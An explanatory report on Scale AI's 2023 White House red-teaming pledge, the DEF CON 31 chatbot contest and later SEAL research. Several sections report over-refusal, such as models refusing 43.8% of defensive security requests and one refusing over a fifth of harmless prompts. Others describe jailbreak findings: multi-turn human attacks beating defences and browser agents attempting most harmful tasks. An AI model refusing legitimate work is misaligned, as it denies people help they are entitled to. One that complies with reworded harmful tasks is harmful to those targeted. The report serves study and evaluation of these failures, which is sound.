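# How Scale AI kept its White House red-teaming commitment, from DEF CON 31 to SEAL

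## What did Scale AI promise in September 2023?

Scale AI is an American company that sells training data and model testing to AI developers. On 12 September 2023 it signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments ("the pledge"), a list of eight promises on safety, security and public trust. The first promise is to red-team AI models, which means looking for their weaknesses by deliberately trying to make them fail or cause harm. Seven other companies signed the same day: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Stability AI. Representatives of the group met Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other senior officials at the White House, according to FedScoop's *Eight more tech companies join White House commitment to manage AI risks*. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others had signed a first version in July.

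OpenAI and Google build and release their own models, so it is fairly clear whose models they promised to test. Scale earned much of its money working on other companies' models, so it is harder to say what its promise required. The answer depends on a few phrases in a short document.

### Scale's business in 2023

Scale started in 2016, when developers of self-driving cars needed large amounts of labelled data, such as street images in which people had marked the cars and pedestrians. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, counts Lyft and General Motors's Cruise among the customers that took Scale past $100 million in revenue by 2020. Scale later took on work for developers of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Scale worked with OpenAI on this technique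 to refine systems like ChatGPT, according to Fast Company Middle East. Sacra puts Scale's annualised revenue for 2023 at $760 million, up 162% in a year, and links the rise to heavy investment in OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, which were all Scale customers.

Freelancers did most of this work. Fortune (2024) described tens of thousands of gig workers in Africa and Asia who worked through Remotasks, a Scale subsidiary. It also described a later shift towards academics, lawyers and other specialists, many of whom worked through another subsidiary, Outlier. The specialists helped test models as well as train them, for clients that included OpenAI, Cohere, Anthropic and Google. Scale calls its paid service for measuring and red-teaming models "test and evaluation".

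The US government was a customer too. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists the US Army and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit alongside Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in its company profile, *Scale AI*. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on Scale's own blog, Fenkell (2026) says that Scale has worked on national security since 2020 and that its systems have run on classified networks for years. Besides testing other companies' systems, Scale offered its own, including Donovan, an AI system for military and intelligence users.

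### The first commitment

Red-teaming came to AI from security work. The law firm WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) defines it as simulating possible attacks or misuse so that the company can work out how to prevent them. With a chatbot, a tester might write prompts meant to get instructions for making a weapon, and record which ones succeed. Red-teaming is internal when a company's own staff do it and external when independent outsiders do.

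Scale signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, which has a one-sentence headline for each promise, followed by a paragraph or more of detail. Under the first headline, companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" in areas that include misuse, societal risks and national security.

The detail begins with research. Signatories agree that the testing of models is still an open scientific problem, and they commit to advancing it. In the same sentence they commit to developing a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed red-teaming regime" for all major public releases of new models within scope. The regime must draw on independent domain experts, who might be virologists or network-security specialists from outside the company. It must also give significant attention to five areas, where they are relevant to what the model can do and how people will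 use it:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model that makes it easier to design or acquire a weapon
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems, including any capacity to control physical equipment
- the capacity of a model to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

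Companies also commit to advancing AI safety research more widely, including research into how AI systems reach their decisions and how to make them robust against misuse. They promise to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures in public transparency reports. The sixth commitment requires such a report for every significant new public release within scope, including the results of adversarial testing. Outsiders can therefore check whether a signatory that has released a model within scope has published a report on how it red-teamed that model.

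The text does not specify how much red-teaming is enough. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), who scored the signatories on their public record in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, object that none of the eight commitments specifies what conduct would satisfy it. On the wording alone, a week of work by two outside experts might or might not be enough.

### Which models the pledge covers

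Under a scope clause near the top of the document, the commitments that mention particular models apply only to generative models that are more powerful overall than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

The scope therefore depends on the signatory's own best model. If a company had one model on sale when it signed, that model is out of scope, however many people use it, and so is a smaller, cheaper version. A stronger successor is in scope, even if it is far weaker than other companies' best models. The word "current" is a little unclear, since it could refer to the day the company signed or the day it releases a new model.

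The July signatories had a different clause. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the threshold was the frontier of the whole industry, and the text named GPT-4, Claude 2 and several other models as examples of it. Had Scale signed that version, it would have owed nothing for any particular model, because it had no model to compare with GPT-4. The September clause brought smaller developers within reach. Other changes to the wording gave signatories more room:

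| | July 2023 | September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in scope | More powerful than any model then released | More powerful than the signatory's own best model |
| Differences between companies | Not mentioned | Responsibilities depend on a company's role |
| The five risk areas | Significant attention to all five | Significant attention where relevant to the model's capabilities and use |
| Limits on red-teaming | None beyond existing law | Consistency with privacy laws, regulations and contractual obligations |

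The mention of contracts matters more to Scale than to most signatories because Scale tests clients' models under agreements that may well forbid it to publish the results.

In the preamble, the signatories accept that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles". However, the document does not list those roles or specify which duties apply to each, which Wang and colleagues criticise. The White House gave essentially the same eight commitments to all 16 companies that eventually signed (Apple joined in July 2024), although their businesses had little in common. As a result, some companies that largely do not develop models promised to guard their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments fit either the individual company or its place in the supply chain.

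### Two readings

Scale mostly tests other firms' models, so its commitment can be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading is that Scale must red-team its own releases, using both its own staff and outsiders. The broad reading is that Scale can meet the commitment by advancing red-teaming in general, for instance by testing other developers' models or building red-teaming tools.

Several passages favour the narrow reading. The scope clause compares new models with those of "the company making the commitment", which makes little sense if the models under test belong to someone else. The red-teaming commitment applies to public releases, and a company ordinarily decides only on its own releases. When Scale's staff test a model for OpenAI, the testing is external to OpenAI, so it is hard to see whose "internal" red-teaming it could be. The clearest support is in the fact sheet that the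 White House issued on the day of the signing, in which the companies commit to security testing "of their AI systems before their release", partly by independent experts.

The text also supports the broad reading. The headline refers to "models or systems" without specifying whose. The promise to advance research on red-teaming mentions no particular model, so the scope clause does not limit it, and a testing company is well placed to keep it. The second commitment includes work on shared standards for red-teaming, which suits a company that sees many developers' models. The preamble provides the strongest support. If responsibilities depend on roles, and Scale's main role was to test models and supply data, it is reasonable to expect its main contribution in those areas.

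The narrow reading fits the document better. The promises to advance research and to build a red-teaming regime are joined by "and" in one sentence, so a company that keeps one has not necessarily kept the other. The preamble may excuse a company from duties that do not suit its role, but a company that releases a model is that model's developer, whatever else it sells. Work on other companies' models does count towards the research promise, and it would be most of what the first commitment required of a signatory that never released a model within scope.

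The detailed regime applies to "major public releases", but a system Scale builds for soldiers and intelligence analysts may never be publicly released in the ordinary sense. Scale could argue that the regime does not cover such a system, even if it is the most powerful one the company has made. Scale would find it harder to exempt the system from the headline promise, which covers "systems" as well as models and does not require a public release. It is also unclear whether a company "produces" a model when it adapts one that another developer trained.

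### What Scale offered as evidence

Scale AI published a statement, *Our Commitments to Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), on the day it signed. In it, the company called itself "the data partner for the leading model developers" and argued that this position had taught it what the whole industry needed. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, said of language models that "we must understand their weaknesses as much as their strengths".

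As evidence, the statement cites the DEF CON challenge, a public contest to break chatbots held at a hacker convention the month before, for which Scale had built the platform. It also cites a document setting out Scale's vision for test and evaluation, along with a platform for carrying it out. Scale called red-teaming a core pillar of its approach and promised to continue "partnering with leading model builders to evaluate the safety of their models". It added that success in keeping the commitments was "contingent on robust foundation model testing and evaluation", a service that Scale sold.

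All of this fits the broad reading, which Scale adopted without arguing for it. The statement included no plan for testing Scale's own systems and did not mention Donovan, a red team for Scale's products, outside experts to examine them, or a future transparency report.

That omission is weak evidence about what Scale did next. Companies rarely put test plans in an announcement, and Palantir's statement to FedScoop the same day was just as general. The timing of Scale's evidence is a more serious problem, because Scale built the DEF CON platform and published its vision before it signed, so neither can show that the pledge changed its conduct. To address this, Wang and colleagues suggest that each company could report, six months after signing, what it had done about each commitment, so that readers could judge what it would have done anyway. The 2023 pledge did not require such reports.

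### Does the pledge still stand?

Wang and colleagues point out that the White House created no mechanism to monitor whether Scale and the other signatories kept their commitments. Companies also face no penalty for ignoring voluntary measures of this kind. The signatories intended the commitments to last until binding rules on "substantially the same issues" replaced them, and the Biden administration called the commitments a bridge to government action.

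After the November 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep to the commitments under Donald Trump, as it reports in *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Only some answered directly, including Scale, whose spokesperson said that it "intends to follow through". Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI after taking office, but the commitments were separate and, according to Wang and colleagues, nobody undid them.

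In September 2026 the Trump administration obtained its own promises from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The companies signed an accord to set up internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and have a board committee review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) does not list Scale among the signatories. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed in early December to hire their auditors by the end of the month, but that the promises remain voluntary.

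A second voluntary agreement is not a regulation, so it does not end the first, and no federal law has ended it either. Duball describes Congress as at an impasse and Trump as opposed to legislation, while the states have concentrated on narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions. The 2023 text does not make clear whether a state law could replace the pledge. Scale supplies and tests models and has not joined the new accord. For a company in that position, the September 2023 pledge therefore remains in effect on its own terms, though it is no more enforceable than it was at the start.

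## What did Scale AI contribute at DEF CON 31?

Scale built the software that participants used in the DEF CON challenge, the chatbot contest that the company cited as evidence when it signed the pledge. The contest ran from 11 to 13 August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual convention in Las Vegas. Its organisers were AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists who work on AI security; SeedAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for wider access to AI; and Humane Intelligence, which assesses AI systems for social harms.

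### How Scale came to build the platform

Sven Cattell, the founder of AI Village, recounts the event's history in AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*. He began planning it after the 2022 convention. DEF CON wanted AI developers on board before it would approve an event at which people would deliberately produce hate speech. A few developers were interested, but after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and users began to publicise its failures, the developers' lawyers and press officers became wary of outsiders looking for more. By the end of January 2023, the organisers had decided to cancel. Austin Carson of SeedAI revived the plan with a trial for about 30 college students at the South by Southwest festival in March. White House science officials took an interest, and their support helped bring the developers back.

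The organisers needed a secure place to store the developers' access keys, the codes that let outside software use a model. The keys had to allow heavy use and keep working even when people repeatedly asked for forbidden content, which would normally get a user banned. According to Cattell, most of the developers were already Scale's customers, and Scale already stored similar keys for its work on training their models. Scale agreed to take part at the end of February, before any developer had firmly committed.

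In the post that launched its paid testing service, Scale AI attributed its selection to its "leadership in this space". The two explanations are compatible, but Cattell helped make the choice, and he cites Scale's customers and its key storage rather than any skill at red-teaming.

On 4 May, the White House publicly announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had committed to take part in a public evaluation of AI systems. It mentioned Scale only as the developer of the evaluation platform.

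Scale therefore agreed to do this work more than six months before it signed the White House pledge, and almost five months before the pledge existed. Scale finished the work in August and signed in September, so the work cannot count as fulfilling the pledge, though it can show that Scale had useful tools and was willing to lend them.

The event fits the pledge better for some developers than for Scale. Two weeks before Scale signed, Mislove (2023) wrote on behalf of the White House science office, in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, that the event "aligns with" the July commitments, which include testing by independent experts. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made those commitments in July and let outsiders test their models in August, although they had agreed to take part in the event before making the commitments.

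### A session at the contest

Each participant had 50 minutes at one of 156 laptops. About 2,500 people queued on the opening day, according to the organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*.

An artist who exhibited in the same room describes the session in Cybernetic Forests' *Cultural Red Teaming*. Participants could switch quickly between several chatbots on a laptop, but the chatbots had code names, so participants could not tell whose model they were attacking. They chose from 21 challenges, with more points for the harder ones. One easy challenge was to make a model get a sum wrong. Another challenge was to extract a fictitious credit card number that the organisers had hidden in the system. Participants submitted the conversations they thought had succeeded, and human judges decided which ones earned points. The top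 three players on the leaderboard won graphics cards worth about $4,500 each.

Scale's software passed messages between the participants and the models, and collected the submissions. Evaluating the models was up to the participants and the researchers who would analyse the data later. Some readers assumed after the May announcement that Scale would also do this, and a commenter who was helping with the event told them in an online discussion, *White House announces new actions to promote responsible AI*, that the platform "isn't doing the evaluation itself". Humane Intelligence led the design of the challenges, working with the developers, the White House and civil society groups. Google provided the laptops.

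Eight developers supplied the models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. Scale did not supply one, so nobody at the contest tested a Scale model. Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI signed the pledge on the same day as Scale, a month after they had let the public attack their models at the contest. If the pledge requires companies to test their own releases, those three could at least cite the contest as an example, but Scale could not. Scale AI's *Responsible AI Scale Evaluation for Public Sector* later stated accurately that the company "contributed a red-teaming platform".

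### What the participants found

Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models and exchanged 164,208 messages. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, they submitted 6,384 conversations for judging, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42% of the submissions. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reports that 15.5% of all conversations were accepted.

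The organisers published a transparency report in April 2024. Its authors came from Humane Intelligence, AI Village, Google and Cohere, and none came from Scale. ITPro Today lists success rates from the report for several of the challenges:

| What participants tried to make the model do | Submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 76% |
| Describe an invented place as real | 61% |
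| Reveal the hidden card number, or grant administrator rights at a fictional company | More than half |
| Misstate US law | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently | 40% |
| Rate one group of people as less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 20% |

Participants submitted only the conversations they believed had worked, so the 76% means the judges agreed with them about three times in four. None of these percentages is a failure rate for the models. The figures also combine eight systems with very different safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT*, Nvidia's model had extra protections, while at least one other had few or none.

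The chatbots made factual errors much more readily than they endorsed abuse. The best-known trick, telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions, failed all 580 times participants tried it. Participants had more success with questions that assumed something false, because the models tended to accept the premise and elaborate on it. An ordinary user could ask such a question by accident.

### The platform's faults

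Cattell and someone who helped run the platform disagree about how well it worked. Cattell writes that it worked badly on the convention's crowded network, which dropped many packets. Pages were slow to load and frustrating to use. Early on the first day, failed logins used up people's registration codes before the system had created their accounts. Scale fixed this by changing how the site sent the login form, but the change put email addresses and passwords into web addresses, which servers routinely log. Cattell says that the organisers removed the passwords from their own logs and that Scale said it had cleaned its logs too.

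The reply came in an unsigned blog post, *DEF CON 31 AIV Post Mortem* (2024), whose author claims to have been one of the platform's main maintainers but does not name an employer. The author refers to "our team" and quotes detailed server statistics, so they plausibly worked for Scale or one of its contractors. Neither is confirmed, and the post should not be read as Scale's official account.

The maintainer reports 99.66% uptime on the first day. Of about 134,500 requests, 390 ended in a server error (the percentage seems to include another 64 errors on the developers' side). The maintainer acknowledges two and a half hours of delays around midday and suspects that the convention's network was restricting traffic. The team ended the delays by adding a relay server. The maintainer blames the problem with registration codes on staff who gave the same single-use code to several people. He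 or she blames the password problem on a network failure at about 15:30, which stopped parts of the page from loading and made some forms fall back to an unsafe default.

The uptime figure covers only requests that reached the server, and it would not count pages that stalled on the way or loaded very slowly as failures, so it does not refute Cattell's complaint. Both accounts of the codes could also be true. The accounts of the passwords conflict, since Cattell describes a deliberate change by Scale and the maintainer describes a side effect of the network trouble. Both people agree that some passwords ended up in web addresses, that the connection was encrypted and that the logs no longer exist in that form. Network trouble was foreseeable at a hacker convention, and a testing company might have prepared for it better. AI Village planned to host most of the platform on site for the next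 contest.

### How good a test was it?

Some critics doubted that the contest was red-teaming. A cybersecurity red team might break into a network, but the participants in Las Vegas only typed prompts. Some experts consider this closer to stress testing, according to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) reports that people debated the name even during the event's closing remarks.

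The pledge uses "red-teaming" loosely enough to include prompting, so its list of risks is a better test of whether the contest met the commitment. Most of the 21 challenges dealt with misinformation or with societal risks such as bias. A few touched on security. None concerned biological or chemical weapons, or a model's capacity to copy itself. Iyengar (2024) notes in *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* that the contest also left out systems that produce images, audio or video.

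The scoring had weaknesses too. Participants needed only one bad answer to earn points, which doesn't show how often a model fails, because a chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Judges could also disagree about what counted as a failure. CyberScoop describes a participant who got a model to rate doctors above other professions. Some judges thought this met the challenge of making a model call one group less valuable than another, while others thought the model had only described the profession's value to society. The format also favoured speed. Anyone who attempted all 21 challenges had less than two and a half minutes for each, and the artist writing in Cybernetic Forests argues that this rewarded known attacks over new ones.

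The limits on disclosure weakened the event most as a check on the developers. The organisers had agreed to keep the models anonymous, and the final report was unlikely to be allowed to compare companies. Cattell told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like". The published conversations do not name the developers, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), and the companies saw the report before its release. Readers therefore cannot find out which company's model failed at what, or whether that company fixed it.

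Most of these were choices by the organisers and the developers, and Scale is not to blame for them. But they limit how much credit Scale can take for the event.

Nobody had publicly tested many companies' models on this scale before, and Cattell's main conclusion was that it is possible. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop, "One thing you just can't do internally is red team at scale". The participants included 220 community college students and others whom company red teams seldom recruit. One native German speaker found that the models stated falsehoods more confidently in German than in English. The organisers released the conversations for researchers to use and called the collection the largest "semi-public" one of its kind. Singh and colleagues, who doubt that red-teaming can hold companies to account without laws behind it, thought the event's greatest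 success might be that it let ordinary people take part.

Public contests have since become much larger. Gray Swan (2025), a company that runs them, recorded 1.8 million attempts to break 22 models in a month-long 2025 challenge with the UK's AI Security Institute. Those models were also anonymous during the contest.

### What changed in 2024

AI Village redesigned its contest for the following year, conceding in the announcement that any single example of bad behaviour "can be dismissed as statistically irrelevant". Participants now had to show that a model tended to fail in a particular way, and to measure the failure against the model's documentation of what it was supposed to do. The organisers promised to publish all the data soon after the event.

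The only target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, so everyone knew whose model had failed. Dreadnode, a security start-up, provided the interface for testing it, as Scale had done the year before. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people filed 200 reports of flaws and earned $7,400 in bounties. Many of them still began by submitting single prompts. On the first day the judges introduced a $50 payment for interesting single cases and kept $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. By that evening they had received so many one-off jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent) that they stopped paying for them.

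## What has SEAL done, and how did Scale's business shape it?

On 8 November 2023, two months after signing the pledge, Scale announced a research lab, the Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab (SEAL). In the announcement, *SEAL* (2023), the company recalled signing the pledge and said it was "thrilled to further our commitment to this cause". Summer Yue, who had worked on Google's Bard chatbot, joined to lead the lab. Its researchers planned to design benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), use AI models to help with red-teaming, build automated graders, and make human graders more accurate.

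McKay calls SEAL the "Safety, Evaluations and Analysis Lab" in *Scale AI Launches New Safety Lab to Advance AI Evaluations*. The web address of Scale's own announcement also contains "analysis lab", so this was probably an earlier name.

Scale wanted products from the lab as well as research. It planned "a suite of broadly applicable evaluation products" for its paid testing platform, starting with risks named in President Biden's executive order on AI, such as dangerous biological materials and cyberattacks. Scale argued that developers were each writing their own safety guidelines and then hiring Scale to apply them, which duplicated work and made the results hard to compare. The criticism is fair, and shared tests would also help outsiders. Scale would be in a strong position too, because it would be selling the tests that everyone used.

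### Red-teaming studies, 2024–2025

SEAL's best-known red-teaming study, MHJ (Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks), examined whether defences that stop automated attacks also stop people. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers a chat window and 30 minutes to get a model to comply with a harmful request. Up to three people independently tried each of the 240 requests. Human reviewers and GPT-4o then checked the apparent successes. The study tested four experimental defences on a small open model, Llama 3 8B.

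Against three of the defences, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, people succeeded with 70% of the requests, although the paper that introduced this defence had reported no successful automated attacks. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks took more than one message, so a test that sends a single prompt could miss many of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not quite even, because the human and automated attacks had different set-ups.

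Scale's business helped here. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading language models before release, and the researchers sorted the jailbreaks using categories that Scale had developed over dozens of commercial projects. Li and colleagues point out that few groups outside industry can afford large-scale human red-teaming. They removed sensitive material from 537 of the successful conversations and published them for other researchers.

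Two months later, *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) examined whether models that refuse harmful requests in a chat still refuse when they can operate a web browser. Its test, BrowserART, has 100 harmful tasks, such as tricking someone by email into revealing their social security number. The researchers ran most of the tasks on imitation websites so that nothing reached the public.

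GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot but attempted 74% of them as a browser agent, without any jailbreak. When people reworded the tasks to get around its safeguards, the agent attempted 98%. GPT-4o also graded the results, and the researchers found that it made mistakes in both directions, though too few to explain a gap that large. The study fits the pledge well because one of the pledge's five risk areas is the effect of connecting a model to tools.

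Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so the percentages are of little use for judging current ones. The methods have stayed more useful, particularly the practice of testing a model in the form in which people will use it.

SEAL's broadest red-teaming benchmark, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It tested 26 models on 500 harmful prompts about weapons, political violence and crime. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, to catch models that seem safe only because they refuse too much. For every harmful prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a model's response would help someone do harm. Three AI judges answered these questions for each response, and the risk score is the average percentage of questions to which most of the judges answered yes.

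| Model | Risk score (0–100) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.09 | 21.8% |
| o1 | 21.69 | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.29 | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.05 | Under 1% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least dangerous help of these four models, but it also refused more than a fifth of the harmless prompts, which the risk scores alone would not show. The benchmark leaves out offensive hacking, which Knight and colleagues found too hard to grade automatically.

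Scale has kept FORTRESS up to date and added about 500 private prompts. By September 2026, the best model in Scale Labs' *Fortress* ranking had a risk score of 8.24, compared with 12.96 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the same enlarged set.

### Capability benchmarks

Much of SEAL's output measured what models can do rather than whether someone can make them misbehave. Humanity's Last Exam, which SEAL created with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses very hard academic questions to test how much a model knows and how well it reasons. It doesn't test whether the model would help a user build a weapon.

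WMDP, a 2024 benchmark from the same partnership, is a borderline case. Its subject is close to the pledge because it measures knowledge that could be useful for biological or cyber attacks. But its questions are plainly worded, which is why Knight and colleagues distinguish it from tests of a model's safeguards.

Scale Labs lists about 50 research papers from SEAL's founding to February 2026. Judging by their titles and summaries, only about five are mainly about red-teaming: the three studies above, one on using jailbroken models to attack other models, and *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (2025), a position paper on research priorities. Several more deal with other safety problems, such as honesty and monitoring AI agents. The site's labels don't help much in identifying the safety papers, because its "Safety, Evaluation and Alignment" category also includes a tutoring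 benchmark and a set of puzzles.

### The agreement with US AISI

In February 2025 Scale signed a research agreement with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), then the government's body for testing AI. Scale announced that the two would develop tests together. Developers could volunteer to have their models tested through Scale and then decide whether to share the results with the government. Scale described this as a system in which the government creates benchmarks "while independent entities conduct the technical testing".

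The announcement listed mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. None of these capabilities is among the pledge's five risk areas, although coding skill bears on hacking. Scale also told developers that they could use what they learned to improve their models' performance. A developer with a poor result could keep it private. Scale was "independent" in the sense that it was neither the developer nor the government, but several of the developers it hoped to test were paying it for other work.

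Scale promised further details within weeks. The first benchmark under the agreement appeared 20 months later, on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). By then the agency had changed its name to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The benchmark's subject had also changed. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry.

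The benchmark, DualChem, consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either honest research or a plan to cause harm. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that more than 30 models answered about half of the questions correctly on average, and the best model answered about 67% correctly. With a model's help, people with chemistry degrees raised their scores from about 32% to about 48%. Models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. Answering is not always a failure, since most people who ask such questions have good reasons.

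DualChem covers the first risk area in the pledge, so it is much closer to what Scale signed than a mathematics test would have been. But it is not quite red-teaming, because the researchers wanted to know how models handle the questions chemists really ask, and so deliberately avoided prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

The agency has published red-teaming research with other partners. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes work with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. The agency may have done more with Scale than either has made public. Fenkell told FedScoop that he could not share details of other work.

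### What Scale stood to gain

Scale had launched its paid test and evaluation platform in August 2023. McKay's *Scale Announces Test & Evaluation Platform for LLMs* lists services including continuous testing, red-teaming and safety certificates. MHJ showed that frequent access to new models makes testers better at the job. But a company that depends on repeat business from its clients has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

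A less obvious conflict of interest arises after a test. McKay explains that developers were to fix the weaknesses red-teamers found by adding examples to their training data, and Scale sells training data. A thorough tester would find more weaknesses, which is good for both safety and Scale's sales. The danger is that Scale would concentrate on problems that more data can fix and pay less attention to those that call for a different design or a delayed release.

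In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hired Scale to develop a framework for testing language models. Government officials can tell testers about real threats that a private company wouldn't know about, and such advice helped DualChem. But Scale also sells AI systems to the military, so it has helped set the standards for a market in which it competes. Fenkell's comments on DualChem were partly a sales pitch. He told FedScoop that Scale could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields.

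The leaderboards raised the conflict most directly. In May 2024, Scale introduced public rankings for coding, mathematics, following instructions and languages other than English (Scale AI, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards*, 2024). It called itself a "third-party model evaluator". *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* reports that the first rankings covered 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. At least four of those developers had been Scale's customers. Scale put its evaluation platform on general sale the day the leaderboards launched.

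To prevent developers from cheating, Scale kept the questions private so that nobody could train a model on them. A developer might record the questions when its models were first tested, so Scale normally ranked only the models from that first round. If it made an exception for a major release, it greyed out the entry and noted the risk. Scale also vetted the experts who graded the answers, published its methods and said it planned to have outside organisations review the work.

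Most of these measures protect the rankings from the developers but do much less to protect them from Scale. Scale writes the questions and also sells training data to the companies it ranks. Because the questions are private, outsiders cannot check whether that data resembles them. *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests* also welcomes the protection against leaks but notes the loss of transparency. An outside audit would help, so the planned reviews are the most important safeguard.

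Scale's announcement quoted two supporters who had worked with the company. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, SEAL's partner on WMDP. Craig Martell, who called Scale "an independent, third-party", headed the Pentagon office when it hired Scale three months before the announcement. These connections don't make their opinions wrong.

### Meta's investment

In June 2025 Meta, one of the AI developers Scale ranked, bought a 49% non-voting stake in Scale for about $14.3 billion and became its largest outside investor. The deal valued Scale at more than $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale's chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work but kept his seat on Scale's board.

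Customers reacted quickly to the deal. OpenAI confirmed that it was winding down its work with Scale, though it had started doing so beforehand. Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, was planning to leave too. They were probably worried more about the confidentiality of their data and research plans than about the fairness of SEAL's rankings. Scale replied that it was still independent and would continue to protect its customers' data.

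Meta's shares carry no votes, which supports Scale's claim, but a company can influence another without voting. By September 2026, Scale Labs had ranked Meta's model Muse Spark joint 22nd of 57 on FORTRESS. That is slight evidence in Scale's favour, but one ranking can't show that Meta has no influence. Some of Scale's older conflicts of interest also ended when major customers left.

SEAL lost most of its leading red-teaming researchers. Yue went to Meta. In papers from October and November 2025, Scale Labs marks her, Julian Michael, Zifan Wang and Cristina Menghini as having done their work while at Scale, which means all four had left. Between them, they had worked on all three main red-teaming studies. Christina Knight, who led the FORTRESS project, had also left by May 2026.

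### Scale Labs

On 9 March 2026 Scale made SEAL's work part of a larger research division. *Introducing Scale Labs* (Liu, 2026) lists the division's five areas as evaluation, AI agents, training methods, business use, and tools for overseeing AI. It mentions adversarial testing under evaluation and oversight tools, as one method among several.

Red-teaming is a small part of what the division publishes. Scale Labs put 27 posts on its blog between January and October 2026 and filed three of them under "Safety & Oversight". Those three covered moral reasoning, users in distress and models that refuse to help cyber defenders, and none was a jailbreak study. The count slightly understates Scale's work, because the company published DualChem and some other security work on its main blog instead. Even so, the six newest papers on Scale Labs' front page in September dealt with speech, medicine,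 drug discovery and AI agents. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), published on 3 December, examines how models answer questions about nuclear policy, which is a safety concern but not red-teaming.

Scale continued some red-teaming after the departures. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with South Korea's AI safety institute, extended FORTRESS to 1,235 harmful prompts in English and Korean. Models generally gave less dangerous answers to the Korean versions, though the researchers had expected that moving a scenario to Korea might get it past safeguards built around American examples. This may be partly because they had designed the jailbreaks in English. When they removed the jailbreaks and asked directly, the open-source models became more harmful in Korean.

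*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) looks at the opposite failure, in which models refuse to help people who are trying to protect a network. Models refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. They refused more often when users explained that they had permission, perhaps because attackers make the same claim.

The newest study, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 24 November 2026), tested six models on 1,849 prompts that asked for help with hacking. The worst performer, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), gave usable offensive help 44% of the time. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%.

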